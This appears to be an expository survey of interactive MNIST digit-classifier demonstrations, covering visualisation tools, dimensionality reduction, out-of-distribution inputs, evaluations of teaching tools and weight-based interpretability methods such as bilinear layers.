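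Harley trained both networks on the original digits and on shifted, rotated and skewed copies, to prepare them for users' drawings. The same MLP design had reached about 97% accuracy in 1998. Harley reports that the new version coped slightly better with these distortions, but gives no figures. The distorted copies probably don't explain the new version's lower accuracy, since training on distorted copies cut the 1998 network's error from 3.05% to 2.5%.

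A conventional diagram has a line for every connection. The MLP has 266,200 connections, enough to fill the space between the layers with solid colour, so Harley's tool draws only the lines into the unit under the pointer. The connections follow a regular pattern, so a user can infer the rest after looking at a few units. The colour of each line shows its weight, and together the lines into a unit form a picture of the input that would activate it most.

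Clicking a unit shows its inputs, calculation and output. If the unit applies a filter, the tool also shows the filter and its patch of the image as small pictures. The drawing pad has an eraser, so a user can gradually turn a 1 into a 2 and watch the activation move from one output unit to the other.

Harley combined features of two earlier tools. *Neural Java*, from the Swiss university EPFL, was a series of exercises, each with a short introduction, a small program and questions. The digit program, which Michel describes in *OCR with Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, reduced 100 mouse-drawn digits to 80 numbers each and trained an MLP on them. Users could then draw their own digits. Because the training digits were also drawn with a mouse, this tool largely avoided the mismatch between training digits and users' drawings that affects MNIST demonstrations. But the problem was tiny, and users couldn't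 see the network.

The other was Andrej Karpathy's ConvNetJS, a 2014 library for training networks in a web browser. The *ConvNetJS MNIST demo* trains a CNN to about 99% accuracy within minutes. The network trains on random 24 by 24 crops of the images and classifies a digit by averaging the probabilities from four such crops. Users can see the activations of every layer, but Harley noted that the layout doesn't show how the layers connect and that users have nowhere to draw a digit.

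An early version of Harley's tool ran the network only when the user pressed a "Go" button. Users didn't know what the button was for and wondered why nothing happened when they drew, so Harley removed it and made the network run after every stroke.

The demonstration only works if the network responds quickly. Harley used three limits from research on computer interfaces. A response within 0.1 seconds feels continuous, and one within 1 second still feels immediate. After 10 seconds, users are likely to turn to something else. The course notes *Week 4* quote the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, who adds that people notice a delay between 0.1 and 1 second but keep their train of thought. If a delay may exceed 10 seconds, the program should show when it will probably finish.

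On a desktop computer, Harley's tool took an average of 36 milliseconds to process a drawing, well within the first limit. On an iPad 2 it took about 250 milliseconds, which meets only the second. On both devices, users could move the diagram around at 60 frames per second. The first limit may be too generous, however. Web Performance Calendar cites a 2017 study of mouse use by Forch, Franke, Rauh and Krems, in which the shortest delay people noticed ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. Harley measured only speed and left it to a future trial to test whether the tool helps students learn.

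### Plotting thousands of digits

Another kind of display shows how thousands of digits relate to one another. Each image is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space, and the display has to fit these points onto a flat screen. *Visualizing MNIST* (Olah, 2014) presents several methods for doing this as interactive plots, where hovering over a point shows its image.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions in which the points spread out most and plots each image by its position along them. This separates many ones from zeros, but other digits overlap. Multidimensional scaling tries to preserve distances instead. If d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j in the original space and dᵢⱼ is their distance on the screen, the method moves the points to reduce

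C = Σ (d*ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)².

A flat plot can't preserve all the distances between digits, but those distances aren't very informative anyway. Olah gives the example of two similar digits 4.5 units apart and two very different ones 12 units apart, less than three times as far.

A third method, t-SNE, aims only to keep each image near its closest neighbours. For image i, it gives every other image j the weight

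pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum covers all images except i. It sets σᵢ so that every image has roughly the same number of effective neighbours, then arranges the points so that a similar set of weights, computed from screen distances, matches these as closely as possible. The plot shows most digits as separate clusters with some internal order. The ones, for example, run from forward-leaning to slightly backward-leaning. But in one of Olah's plots the zeros form two clusters, only because a group of sixes got stuck between them.

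The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that strongly and very weakly separated data can produce exactly the same plot. The weights are a softmax of the negative squared distances, each divided by 2σᵢ², so adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the weights unchanged, just as adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if the squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them, points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances 31.6 and 31.8, which are almost equal, but t-SNE can still draw the same clusters.

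Unusual points can disappear into these clusters. In a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA mostly kept them apart. A scribble could likewise end up inside a cluster of eights. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that analysts often interpret the distances between clusters, even though t-SNE doesn't preserve those distances.

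*Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's tool of the same name, which lets users check a plot. Users can switch between PCA, t-SNE and projections of their own design, in two or three dimensions. Clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours with their distances. The tool can display MNIST digits as small images, so a user can see whether an oddly placed 6 looks like a 0.

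In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) plotted each image by the network's ten output probabilities instead of its pixels. Their display slowly rotates the ten-dimensional cloud of points while projecting it onto the screen. An image that the network assigns to one digit with full confidence lies at one of ten corners, and an image split evenly between two digits lies halfway between their corners. Users can drag the corners to pull overlapping groups apart.

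During training, the display showed the ones moving to their corner at the 14th pass over the data and the sevens at the 21st, long after the other digits. This was hard to see in t-SNE plots, where each point's position depends on all the others. These plots also kept changing after the network had settled. A plot of the loss for each digit shows the same delay, but only to someone who thinks to separate the digits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as t-SNE make better use of two dimensions for finding clusters. A flat projection of ten dimensions can place very different outputs on the same spot, so the display has to keep moving.

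### Training in the browser

Some recent tools let users draw while the network is still training. *CV Lab 3* updates the weights 12 times per animation frame, then classifies whatever is on the canvas. At first the bar for each digit is near 10%, and over a few minutes the bar for the right digit can rise to 95%. The technology is not new, since the companion exercise, *CV Lab 2* (2026), runs on ConvNetJS and doesn't need a graphics chip.

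Harley's tool used the graphics chip only to draw the diagram and ran the network on the main processor. Tools can now also train networks on the graphics chip through WebGPU, a newer browser interface that lets web pages run general calculations there. The MLP in the *MNIST Interactive Demo* was trained this way, entirely in a browser, and made 250 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The demonstration displays the network's weights as well as its activations. Because the calculations run on the user's device, a tool like this needs no server to train the network, and the drawings can stay on the device.

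Training can make a page slow to respond if it competes with the drawing pad for processor time. *Exploring Neural Networks Visually in the Browser*, a tool for simpler problems than digits, avoids this by running the network in a separate thread. Another option is to train the network in advance. Imperial College London's demonstration uses stored weights to let users step through 20 passes of training and watch the filters' outputs change from noise to recognisable patterns.

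### Answers to scribbles

A ten-digit classifier labels a drawing as a digit even if the user draws a star. Softmax divides 100% among the ten digits, and the program reports the digit with the highest probability. That probability can be very high. If the logit for "seven" is 5 and the other nine are 0, softmax gives seven 94%. The result is the same if the logit for seven is −10 and the others are −15, because only the differences between logits matter. Softmax therefore discards any sign that the drawing is a poor match for all ten digits.

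Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave images of random noise to an MLP trained on MNIST. The probability of its top answer averaged 91%. In a random pair of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top probability about 90% of the time, so the simplest remedy is to give no answer when that probability is below some threshold. To reject noise like this, the threshold would have to be well above 91%, which would also reject some legible digits.

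Noise is also easier to reject than a scribble, because a scribble has strokes like those in digits. Thresholds can fail badly on inputs that resemble the training data. In *FLINT* (2026), a study of wireless signals, a threshold that kept about 90% of the familiar inputs rejected only 11% of the unfamiliar ones.

A better approach is to include non-digits in training. The developer can add an eleventh class for them, or keep the ten classes and train the network to give non-digits equal probabilities. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, took the second approach. For a digit, the loss is the usual −log p for the correct class. For a non-digit it is

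−(1/10) Σ log pₖ,

which is lowest when all ten probabilities are 10%. A further term keeps the activations for non-digits small. Networks trained in this way handled unfamiliar images, including letters, significantly better than those with a threshold or an extra class. The result still depends on the examples, and a network trained with letters as its non-digits may not reject a star.

A separate network can also check whether a drawing is a digit. Bakshi (2024), in *Is it a Digit?*, trained one on digits with varying amounts of noise to estimate this probability. Because this teaches the network to detect noise, it might still accept a cleanly drawn letter.

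Ambiguous digits need different treatment, because a drawing halfway between a 4 and a 9 is still a digit. *WisdomNet* (2026) describes a classifier that can reject an image instead of labeling it, tested on pairs of digits. It rejected fewer than 4% of images on average, but almost 10% when the choice was between 2 and 3. A demonstration can show both high bars so the user sees that the network's output is split between two digits.

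An empty canvas has no centre of mass, since the formula would divide by zero, and a network that receives a blank image will still output a digit. The program should check for ink first and leave the bars empty if there is none.

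## Teaching with digits and measuring what learners gain

Digit demonstrations usually accompany lessons in which students also train a network themselves. Harley built a digit demonstration for students but left open how much they would learn from it. Many later evaluations of such tools have collected users' opinions, and fewer have tested what users know afterwards.

### The usual order of lessons

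Lessons with digits tend to start with a linear classifier, then add a hidden layer and convolution, and end with inputs that fool the network. *Hello Deep Learning*, a series of blog posts, begins with a one-layer network that distinguishes 3s from 7s. The task is easy, so students can concentrate on weighted sums, loss and gradient descent. They can also arrange the weights in a 28 by 28 grid and see where ink counts towards each digit. The series then adds 128 hidden units and moves on to all ten digits.

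Michael Nielsen goes straight from single units to a hidden layer in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He chose digits because hand-coded rules soon fail on them, while a short program can learn the task without much computing power. For example, any precise rule that identifies a 9 by its loop at the top and stroke at the lower right runs into exceptions. Nielsen's program has 74 lines and uses no neural network library, so students can read every step of the calculation, including backpropagation.

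The table follows the order of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, from the simplest methods to the most accurate. The rows from 97.80% onwards come from a later chapter.

| Method | Test images correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 10% |
| Digit with the closest average darkness | 22.25% |
| Support vector machine, default settings | 94.35% |
| MLP, 30 hidden units | 95.42% |
| MLP, 100 hidden units | 96.59% |
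| MLP, 100 hidden units, with softmax and longer training | 97.80% |
| One convolutional layer added | 98.78% |
| Second convolutional layer added | 99.06% |
| Hidden units that turn negative sums into zero | 99.23% |
| Training set enlarged with shifted copies | 99.37% |
| Two layers of 1,000 units, half switched off at random during training | 99.60% |
| Five such networks voting | 99.67% |

The darkness method scores more than twice as high as random guessing, although it ignores shape. This teaches students to compare a network's score with that of a simple method before calling it good.

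Nielsen also shows what happens when the step size is wrong. The MLPs in the first chapter train well with a step size of 3. With a step size of 0.001, the larger one gets only 21% of the test images right after 30 passes, but its score is rising, which suggests taking larger steps. With a step size of 100, the smaller one stays at about 10%, and nothing in the output indicates why, so a student might suspect the starting weights, the amount of data or the design of the network. Students don't get this practice in finding faults from tutorials that supply working settings.

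Teachers can use a fault in Nielsen's first chapter as an example. Its scores are the best of three runs, and the 95.42% is the highest test score from any pass, so the test images helped choose the result. In the later chapter, he uses validation images to choose the pass and the run.

Students learn from convolution that a network can have an assumption about images built into it. Adding a layer of 20 filters cut mistakes from 220 to 122. Later changes gained much less. When Nielsen enlarged a fully connected layer from 100 to 1,000 units, accuracy rose from 99.37% to 99.43%, a gain of six images, which he did not consider a convincing improvement.

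### The 3Blue1Brown network

The University of Washington's lesson *neural networks*, in which students count the parameters of an MLP and a CNN, opens with a video from 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's series of animated mathematics lessons. The written version is 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* The network in it has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and ten outputs. Each unit has one bias and a weight for every unit in the layer before, which gives

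784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights,

16 + 16 + 10 = 42 biases,

and 13,002 parameters in total. Over 96% of them belong to the first hidden layer. Sanderson chose 16 units mainly because they fit on the screen.

He chose two hidden layers because he hoped the network might recognise digits in stages. People recognise a 9 by its loop and its line, and a loop consists of short edges. Units in the first hidden layer might therefore detect edges, and units in the second might combine these into loops and lines. The output units would then only have to learn which parts make up each digit.

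Suitable weights can make a unit detect an edge. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 for five neighbouring pixels in a row, −1 for the five pixels above them and the five below, and 0 for all others. Its bias is −3. The unit adds the bias to the weighted sum to get z, then applies the sigmoid function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a thin horizontal stroke covers exactly the five middle pixels, z is 2 and the activation is 0.88. Blank paper gives 0.05, and solid ink over all 15 pixels gives almost 0. A stroke one pixel lower also gives almost 0, so this unit, unlike a convolutional filter, detects the edge in only one place.

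The trained network in 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but the pictures of its first-layer weights look "almost random", with loose blobs instead of the expected short edges. Units in the second hidden layer receive 16 activations instead of pixels, so their weights don't form such pictures, and the lesson doesn't directly show whether any of these units respond to loops. Visual inspection is only a first check, since formal analysis can find structure that people miss when they look at the weights.

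The lesson then gives the network an image of random noise, and the network labels it a 5 as confidently as it labels a real 5. Softmax doesn't cause this, because each output unit applies the sigmoid function separately and all ten outputs could have been near 0. 3Blue1Brown attributes much of the problem to training, in which every image showed a clear, centred digit and the loss never rewarded an uncertain answer. One noise image is weak evidence, but Hendrycks and Gimpel found similar overconfidence when they measured an MLP's response to noise.

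Users can explore the same network by drawing a 3 and slowly extending it into an 8. They watch which first-layer units change as the network's answer changes, then look at those units' weights to work out why. Teachers could have students predict the result first. *CNN Explainer* (2020), which describes a tool for exploring a CNN, cites research on using animations to teach algorithms. The animations didn't automatically improve learning, but they helped when they prompted students to make predictions.

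A student who stops after the first 3Blue1Brown lesson may believe that the network really detects edges and loops. Nielsen similarly suggests that four hidden units might each detect part of a 0, but he warns that a trained network need not work this way. Imperial College London tells users of its demonstration to look for edges in the first convolutional layer and parts of digits in the second. When Nielsen displayed the 20 first-layer filters of a trained CNN, he saw clear light and dark regions but found it hard to tell what the filters detected. Teachers who use the edges-and-loops explanation can have students check it against the weights.

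### What users' ratings measure

In the evaluation of *CNN Explainer*, 16 students each spent about 50 minutes exploring the tool while thinking aloud. The tool's network classifies small colour photographs, not digits. The students' average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand. Many watched the animation of a filter sliding across an image but reported understanding convolution only after they had read the text or opened the view with the formula. One student could calculate every layer but didn't know why the network needed them. These observations can help a designer improve the tool, but the study didn't measure how much the students learned because nobody tested their knowledge before or after.

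*GAN Lab* (2018) provides even less evidence that users learn from the tool. It shows two networks training against each other: one generates fake points on a plane, and the other classifies points as real or fake. The paper describes how two imaginary users might learn from the tool and how pilot users' comments changed its design, but leaves the study of educational benefits to future work.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared their tool, NeuroViz, with six others, including CNN Explainer and GAN Lab. NeuroViz animates the training of a small MLP. Green pulses show activations moving forward, red pulses show errors moving back, and the weights into a unit change only when the error reaches it. The built-in datasets are Iris, which has four measurements of each flower and covers three species, and a diabetes dataset with six input values. Neither contains digits or other images.

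Thirty-one graduate students in computer science and data science spent five to seven minutes on each tool and rated it on the System Usability Scale, which uses ten statements about ease of use to give a score from 0 to 100. Thirty of them also ranked five of the tools from 1 (best) to 5. TensorFlow Playground, the closest rival, lets users train small networks on simple datasets, and Netron displays a network's structure without training it.

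| Tool | Usability | Clarity rank | Usefulness rank | Trust rank | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 80.97 | 2.47 | 2.23 | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.82 | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.40 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.48 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| GAN Lab | 64.92 | 2.87 | 2.93 | 2.87 | 2.90 |
| Netron | 59.76 | 4.00 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.93 |

The remaining two tools, LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer, scored about 67 for usability. Sharma and Rawassizadeh evaluated them in a separate phase and left them out of the rankings.

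NeuroViz's usability score falls in the range usually called excellent, but its lead over TensorFlow Playground could easily be due to chance. The two tools also ranked close together, with NeuroViz ahead overall and on usefulness, and TensorFlow Playground ahead on clarity and trust. Twelve participants named TensorFlow Playground the most effective tool, and ten named NeuroViz.

These results provide little evidence about learning. The usability scale covers qualities such as whether a system is cumbersome, and a tool can be pleasant to use without teaching anything. All the participants had already studied activations, backpropagation and optimisation. They could judge whether an animation illustrated these ideas well, but one doubted that a newcomer would understand it. In response to a question about all the tools together, Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that 73% of participants said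 the tools had changed their view of how transparent neural networks are. This figure is 19 of the 26 who gave a clear answer, or 61% of all 31 participants.

A teaching tool may also get higher ratings from experienced users than from the beginners it is meant for. *GNN101* (2024) describes a tool for teaching graph neural networks, which work on data such as links between people. Seven teaching assistants and seven students tried it, and the students generally gave lower ratings for usability and usefulness. The assistants found the option to explore different combinations of data, task and model the most useful feature, but the students gave it their lowest rating.

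### Randomised comparisons

Students can like a tool better than a text without learning more from it. *exploRNN* (2020) tested a tool that teaches recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. The researchers randomly assigned 37 students from a deep learning course to the tool or to a text with the same information. Both groups took just over 40 minutes on average, then answered 11 open questions that required them to recall facts, explain ideas or apply them to new cases.

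| Questions | Text group | Tool group |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| Comprehension | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Transfer to new cases | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All questions | 68.5% | 65.5% |

The researchers predicted that the tool group would do better on all three kinds of question. They report a significant advantage for the text group on recall and no significant difference on the other two. The evidence on recall is weaker than reported. The stated p-value is 0.028, but the test statistic (F = 3.91, with 1 and 34 degrees of freedom) corresponds to 0.056. The lower figure is correct only for a one-sided test for an advantage to the text group, which is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. The tool group led on transfer by about a third of a point out of three, but scores varied so much that this could easily be chance.

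The tool group nevertheless rated how much it liked its material at 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the text. It also gave the tool a usability score of 84, higher than NeuroViz's. One participant forgot an algorithm's name because using the tool didn't require it. The researchers suggest that successful experiments may also have made users feel they knew enough to take the test. However, the tool group spent almost as long on the material as the text group did.

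Rențea, Migut and Krijthe (2025), in *Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?*, tested students both before and after the lesson. They recruited 40 first-year computer science students at Delft University of Technology who had taken no machine learning course. Twenty got interactive plots with their reading, and the other 20 got still images of the plots with the same text. The researchers measured each student's gain as

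g = (post − pre) / (1 − pre),

where pre and post are the shares of questions answered correctly. A student who goes from 10% to 55% has a gain of 0.5, half of what was left to learn.

For gradient descent, the average gain was 0.50 with interactive plots and 0.49 with still images, although the interactive group had an extra plot because one of the three had no sensible still version. With only 20 students in each group, the true difference could be as large as about 0.17 in either direction, so the study rules out only large effects. For principal component analysis, the interactive group gained significantly more. Motivation did not differ between the groups for either topic.

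Interactivity can also harm learning. Rențea and colleagues cite an electrical engineering study in which more interactive material did not change students' grasp of concepts and worsened their understanding of procedures.

Both randomised trials used the kind of design that Harley called ideal, but neither tested Harley's tool or used digits. *exploRNN* cites Harley's tool and describes its own study as the first quantitative evaluation of an interactive interface for learning about neural networks, so its researchers evidently knew of no earlier trial of it.

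### A classroom trial with digits

A trial with digits could randomly assign students to either a drawing demonstration or still images with the same explanations. Both groups would need equal time and the same examples. If only the first group saw the network mislabel a scribble, a difference in scores might come from that example rather than the drawing pad. Assigning individual students is better than assigning whole classes, because classes also differ in their teachers.

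A pre-test should cover what the lesson teaches. In *exploRNN*, the pre-test covered neural networks in general, so it could not measure gains on recurrent networks. Rențea and colleagues asked the same questions before and after the lesson, which allows a direct comparison but also shows students what to look for. Two equally hard sets of questions would avoid this if half the students took them in the opposite order.

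Some questions should require students to apply ideas to cases the lesson did not cover. A student who has counted the parameters of the 3Blue1Brown network could work out how many weights a first layer of 16 units needs for colour images 32 pixels on a side. With three colour values per pixel, the answer is 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152. Another question could ask what happens to an MLP and a CNN if someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way before training, where the correct answer is that only the CNN would do worse. These questions should not use screens from the demonstration, because only one group would have seen them. The markers should not know which group a student was in.

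Both randomised trials tested students right after they had studied the material, so the results could not show what students remembered later. A text might give students an early lead on terms that they soon forget, or a demonstration might leave them remembering a misread digit but not why it was misread. A second test several weeks later, with new questions, would help distinguish these outcomes from lasting learning.

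The trial would also need more students than the earlier ones. A common rule of thumb for the number per group is

n ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of students' scores. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level. For a difference of half the spread, each group needs about 64 students. With 20 per group, as at Delft, the difference would have to be about 0.9 times the spread. Few single classes are large enough, but several could run the same trial, with random assignment within each class.

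A coding assistant can now write a program like Nielsen's on request, so a working classifier no longer shows that the student understands it. This makes it important to test the programming exercise too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence with MicroPython* compared teaching methods and reports significantly higher learning outcomes for students who wrote neural networks from scratch in a version of Python for small devices. A trial could have one group build the classifier with a coding assistant and another build it without, then test both groups without the assistant. The test could give students a program with a step size of 100 and ask them to find out why its score stays near 10%.

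## Working out what a digit network computes from its weights

A trained network's output for any drawing depends only on its weights and the pixels. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activations, what computation it performs. This is easy for a linear digit classifier but hard for a network with even one hidden layer. For example, 3Blue1Brown found that the first-layer weights of its network looked almost random.

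### Weight images of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has one weight per pixel for each digit. Its logit for digit k is

zₖ = Σ wₖᵢxᵢ + bₖ,

where xᵢ is the amount of ink at pixel i. Arranging the 784 weights for a digit in a 28 by 28 grid gives a weight image, usually with blue for positive weights and red for negative ones. Ink on a blue pixel raises the logit, and ink on a red pixel lowers it. The products wₖᵢxᵢ and the bias add up exactly to the logit, so the ten weight images and ten biases describe the classifier completely.

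A single weight image can still mislead, because adding the same picture to all ten images would leave the probabilities unchanged. To see why a classifier prefers an 8 to a 3, it is better to subtract one weight image from the other:

z₈ − z₃ = Σ (w₈ᵢ − w₃ᵢ)xᵢ + (b₈ − b₃).

Suppose the digits are only three pixels wide and five tall, with ink where the diagram has a hash sign.

```
  3       8       weight for 8 minus weight for 3
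# # #   # # #              0  0  0
. . #   # . #              2  0  0
# # #   # # #              0  0  0
. . #   # . #              2  0  0
# # #   # # #              0  0  0
```

Both digits have ink along the top, so both weight images might show a bright bar there, but the bars cancel in the difference. Only the two pixels that close the loops of the 8 remain. If the difference in bias is −2, the 8 scores 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and the 3 scores −2. For each image, softmax over these two digits gives the correct one a probability of 88%. An 8 with a gap at the lower left scores 0, so the two digits are equally probable.

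Weight images from real digits are more speckled than this. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the ink at its pixel, so it is always zero for a pixel near the border that is blank in every training image. The weights for such a pixel keep their random starting values unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have ink in the same images, so training determines their combined effect more firmly than their individual weights.

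### Why hidden layers make the images unreliable

Many MLPs use hidden units that turn negative sums into zero. With one hidden layer of such units, the logit for digit k, leaving out its bias, is

zₖ = Σ uₖⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ·x is the weighted sum of the pixels for hidden unit j and uₖⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. For any one drawing, some units are at zero and the rest behave linearly. Adding up the weight images of the active units, each multiplied by its output weight, gives an image that works like a linear classifier's. However, it applies only to drawings that activate the same units. A layer of 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active units, about 10⁹⁰. Images of this kind, calculated for one input at a time, are the basis of many attribution maps.

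It is also impossible to combine the two layers into a single image by ignoring the zeros. For example, a network with two pixels, a and b, might add the activations of two hidden units, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Its output is the absolute difference in ink between the pixels. Multiplying the weights through the layers gives a total weight of 1 − 1 = 0 for pixel a and −1 + 1 = 0 for pixel b, so the combined weight image is blank, even though the network responds strongly when only one pixel has ink.

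### Bilinear layers

One way round this problem is to use hidden units that are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, took up a suggestion by the researcher Lee Sharkey to use bilinear layers. Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

hₐ = (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x).

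Multiplying out the brackets gives a weight for every pair of pixels. The logit for digit k is a weighted sum of the hidden units, with output weights pₖₐ, so it also consists of pairs:

zₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ = xᵀQx, where qᵢⱼ = Σₐ pₖₐwₐᵢvₐⱼ.

Each digit has its own matrix Q, which fully describes the layer's effect on that digit's logit. If the layer's inputs are raw pixels, Q has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries, far too many to interpret directly.

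Two steps make it readable. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of qᵢⱼ and qⱼᵢ affects the logit, and replacing both with their average makes Q symmetric. Any symmetric matrix can then be split into eigenvectors eᵢ, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, with a number λᵢ, the eigenvalue, for each. The logit becomes

zₖ = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)².

Each eigenvector has one entry per pixel, so it can be viewed as an image. The formula compares this image with the drawing, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. An eigenvector raises the logit if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative. Because the result is squared, swapping blue and red in the image makes no difference. A drawing can match either the blue regions or the red ones, but ink in both cancels out.

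A bilinear unit can calculate (a − b)² for the two pixels in the earlier example. This equals a² − 2ab + b², so Q has 1 in its two diagonal entries and −1 in the other two. One eigenvalue is 2, and its eigenvector is positive at one pixel and equally negative at the other. The other eigenvalue is 0, so a single image of the first eigenvector describes the whole calculation, whereas multiplying through the layers of the ordinary network gave a blank image.

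### What the eigenvectors look like on digits

The digit networks of Pearce and colleagues first pass the pixels through a linear layer. The researchers use this layer's weights to turn the eigenvectors back into images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. The top positive eigenvector usually resembles the whole digit or a characteristic curve in it. For the 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors respond to evidence against a digit. For example, the first one for the 4 matches ink that would probably turn a 4 into a 9.

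The small eigenvalues have little effect on accuracy. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, kept only ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The top eigenvectors also depend little on the random starting weights. Their cosine similarity between networks of the same size was 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical images.

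Reading one image at a time can still be misleading. In the earlier version, the three drawings that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. A negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image and probably cancels this effect. Similarly, one badly drawn 5 got about equally large positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the logit for 5 much less than the logits for 6 and 8.

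Clear images also depend on how the network was trained. When it was trained without added noise, the eigenvectors had large values at pixels near the edge, where few digits have ink. This is a sign of overfitting that a good test score would not reveal. To check that the overfitting affected the network's answers, Pearce and colleagues built a mask from an eigenvector, using only edge pixels with ink in fewer than 1% of images. Adding the mask to test digits pushed the answers towards the digit they had chosen more than adding randomly rearranged masks did.

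### What bilinear layers cost

The networks in *Weight-based Decomposition* seem to lose little accuracy on digits. They classified 98.05% of validation images correctly without added noise and 98.34% with it. Adding weight decay as well gave the cleanest images but returned accuracy to the level without either. An ordinary MLP with 800 hidden units gets about 98.4% on the test set, but the comparison is rough because the training differed.

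Pearce and colleagues more carefully measured how much bilinear layers reduce performance in small language models trained on simple stories. They compared these layers with ReGLU and SwiGLU, which also multiply two sums but first pass one of them through a bent or curved function.

| Training | Bilinear loss | ReGLU loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes over the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
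| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but the bilinear layers ran faster, so the difference almost disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time. Existing models can also be converted to bilinear ones. Gradually removing the curved function from a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it, raised its loss by about 0.05 compared with continued training alone.

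The larger drawback is that the method doesn't extend easily to deep networks. In a network with two bilinear layers of width 300, each of the 300 eigenvectors of the second layer has 300 of its own in the first, which makes 90,000 per digit. Large eigenvalues can guide the search. For the digit 6, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found one prominent positive eigenvector in the second layer, built partly from sharp lines found in a 6, and one prominent negative eigenvector, built partly from vague 6-like shapes. They suggest, but did not test, that the pair helps the network tell real 6s from near misses, since a near miss would match the vague shapes but not the sharp lines.

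An eigenvector may also have more than one meaning. One eigenvector for the digit 1 has its blue region along one slant and its red region along another, so it responds to 1s with either slant. Because eigenvectors must be perpendicular, the method can split a single pattern across several of them.

### Quadratic approximations of ordinary networks

A related method leaves the network as it is. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, start with an ordinary MLP f with one hidden layer and look for the simpler functions that come closest to it. For a linear function βᵀx + α, the best coefficients are

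β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)],

where Cov measures how quantities vary together. This is the usual formula for fitting a line, and it normally requires running the network on many examples. Belrose and Rigg calculate it from the weights instead. They assume that the images of each digit follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and covariances as the real images, an assumption that suits MNIST unusually well. The same approach gives a quadratic function, whose matrices have eigenvectors that can be viewed as before. But 784 pixels form 307,720 pairs, including each pixel with itself, which made the exact calculation too large. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from a simpler assumption and improved the quadratic function by gradient descent.

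The quadratic function explained more than 95% of the variance in the MLP's outputs on artificial digits drawn from these distributions. The linear function's fit worsened sharply after 500 to 1,000 training steps, while the quadratic function's fit stayed almost constant. The network thus seems to learn something close to ten weight images first and add the effects of pairs of pixels later. The remaining variance may still matter, since it could come from the unusual digits that a linear or quadratic classifier gets wrong.

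The linear function depends on ten patterns. To test whether the MLP used them too, Belrose and Rigg removed them from every test image. People could still read the digits, but the MLP did no better than chance. Removing just four of the patterns brought its accuracy below 50%.

### Casper's challenge

In these studies, researchers applied a method to a network and task they had chosen themselves. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper calls much of the field's progress "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Casper worried that methods developed on convenient problems might not work on the ones that matter, such as finding a hidden fault that appears only after a model is released.

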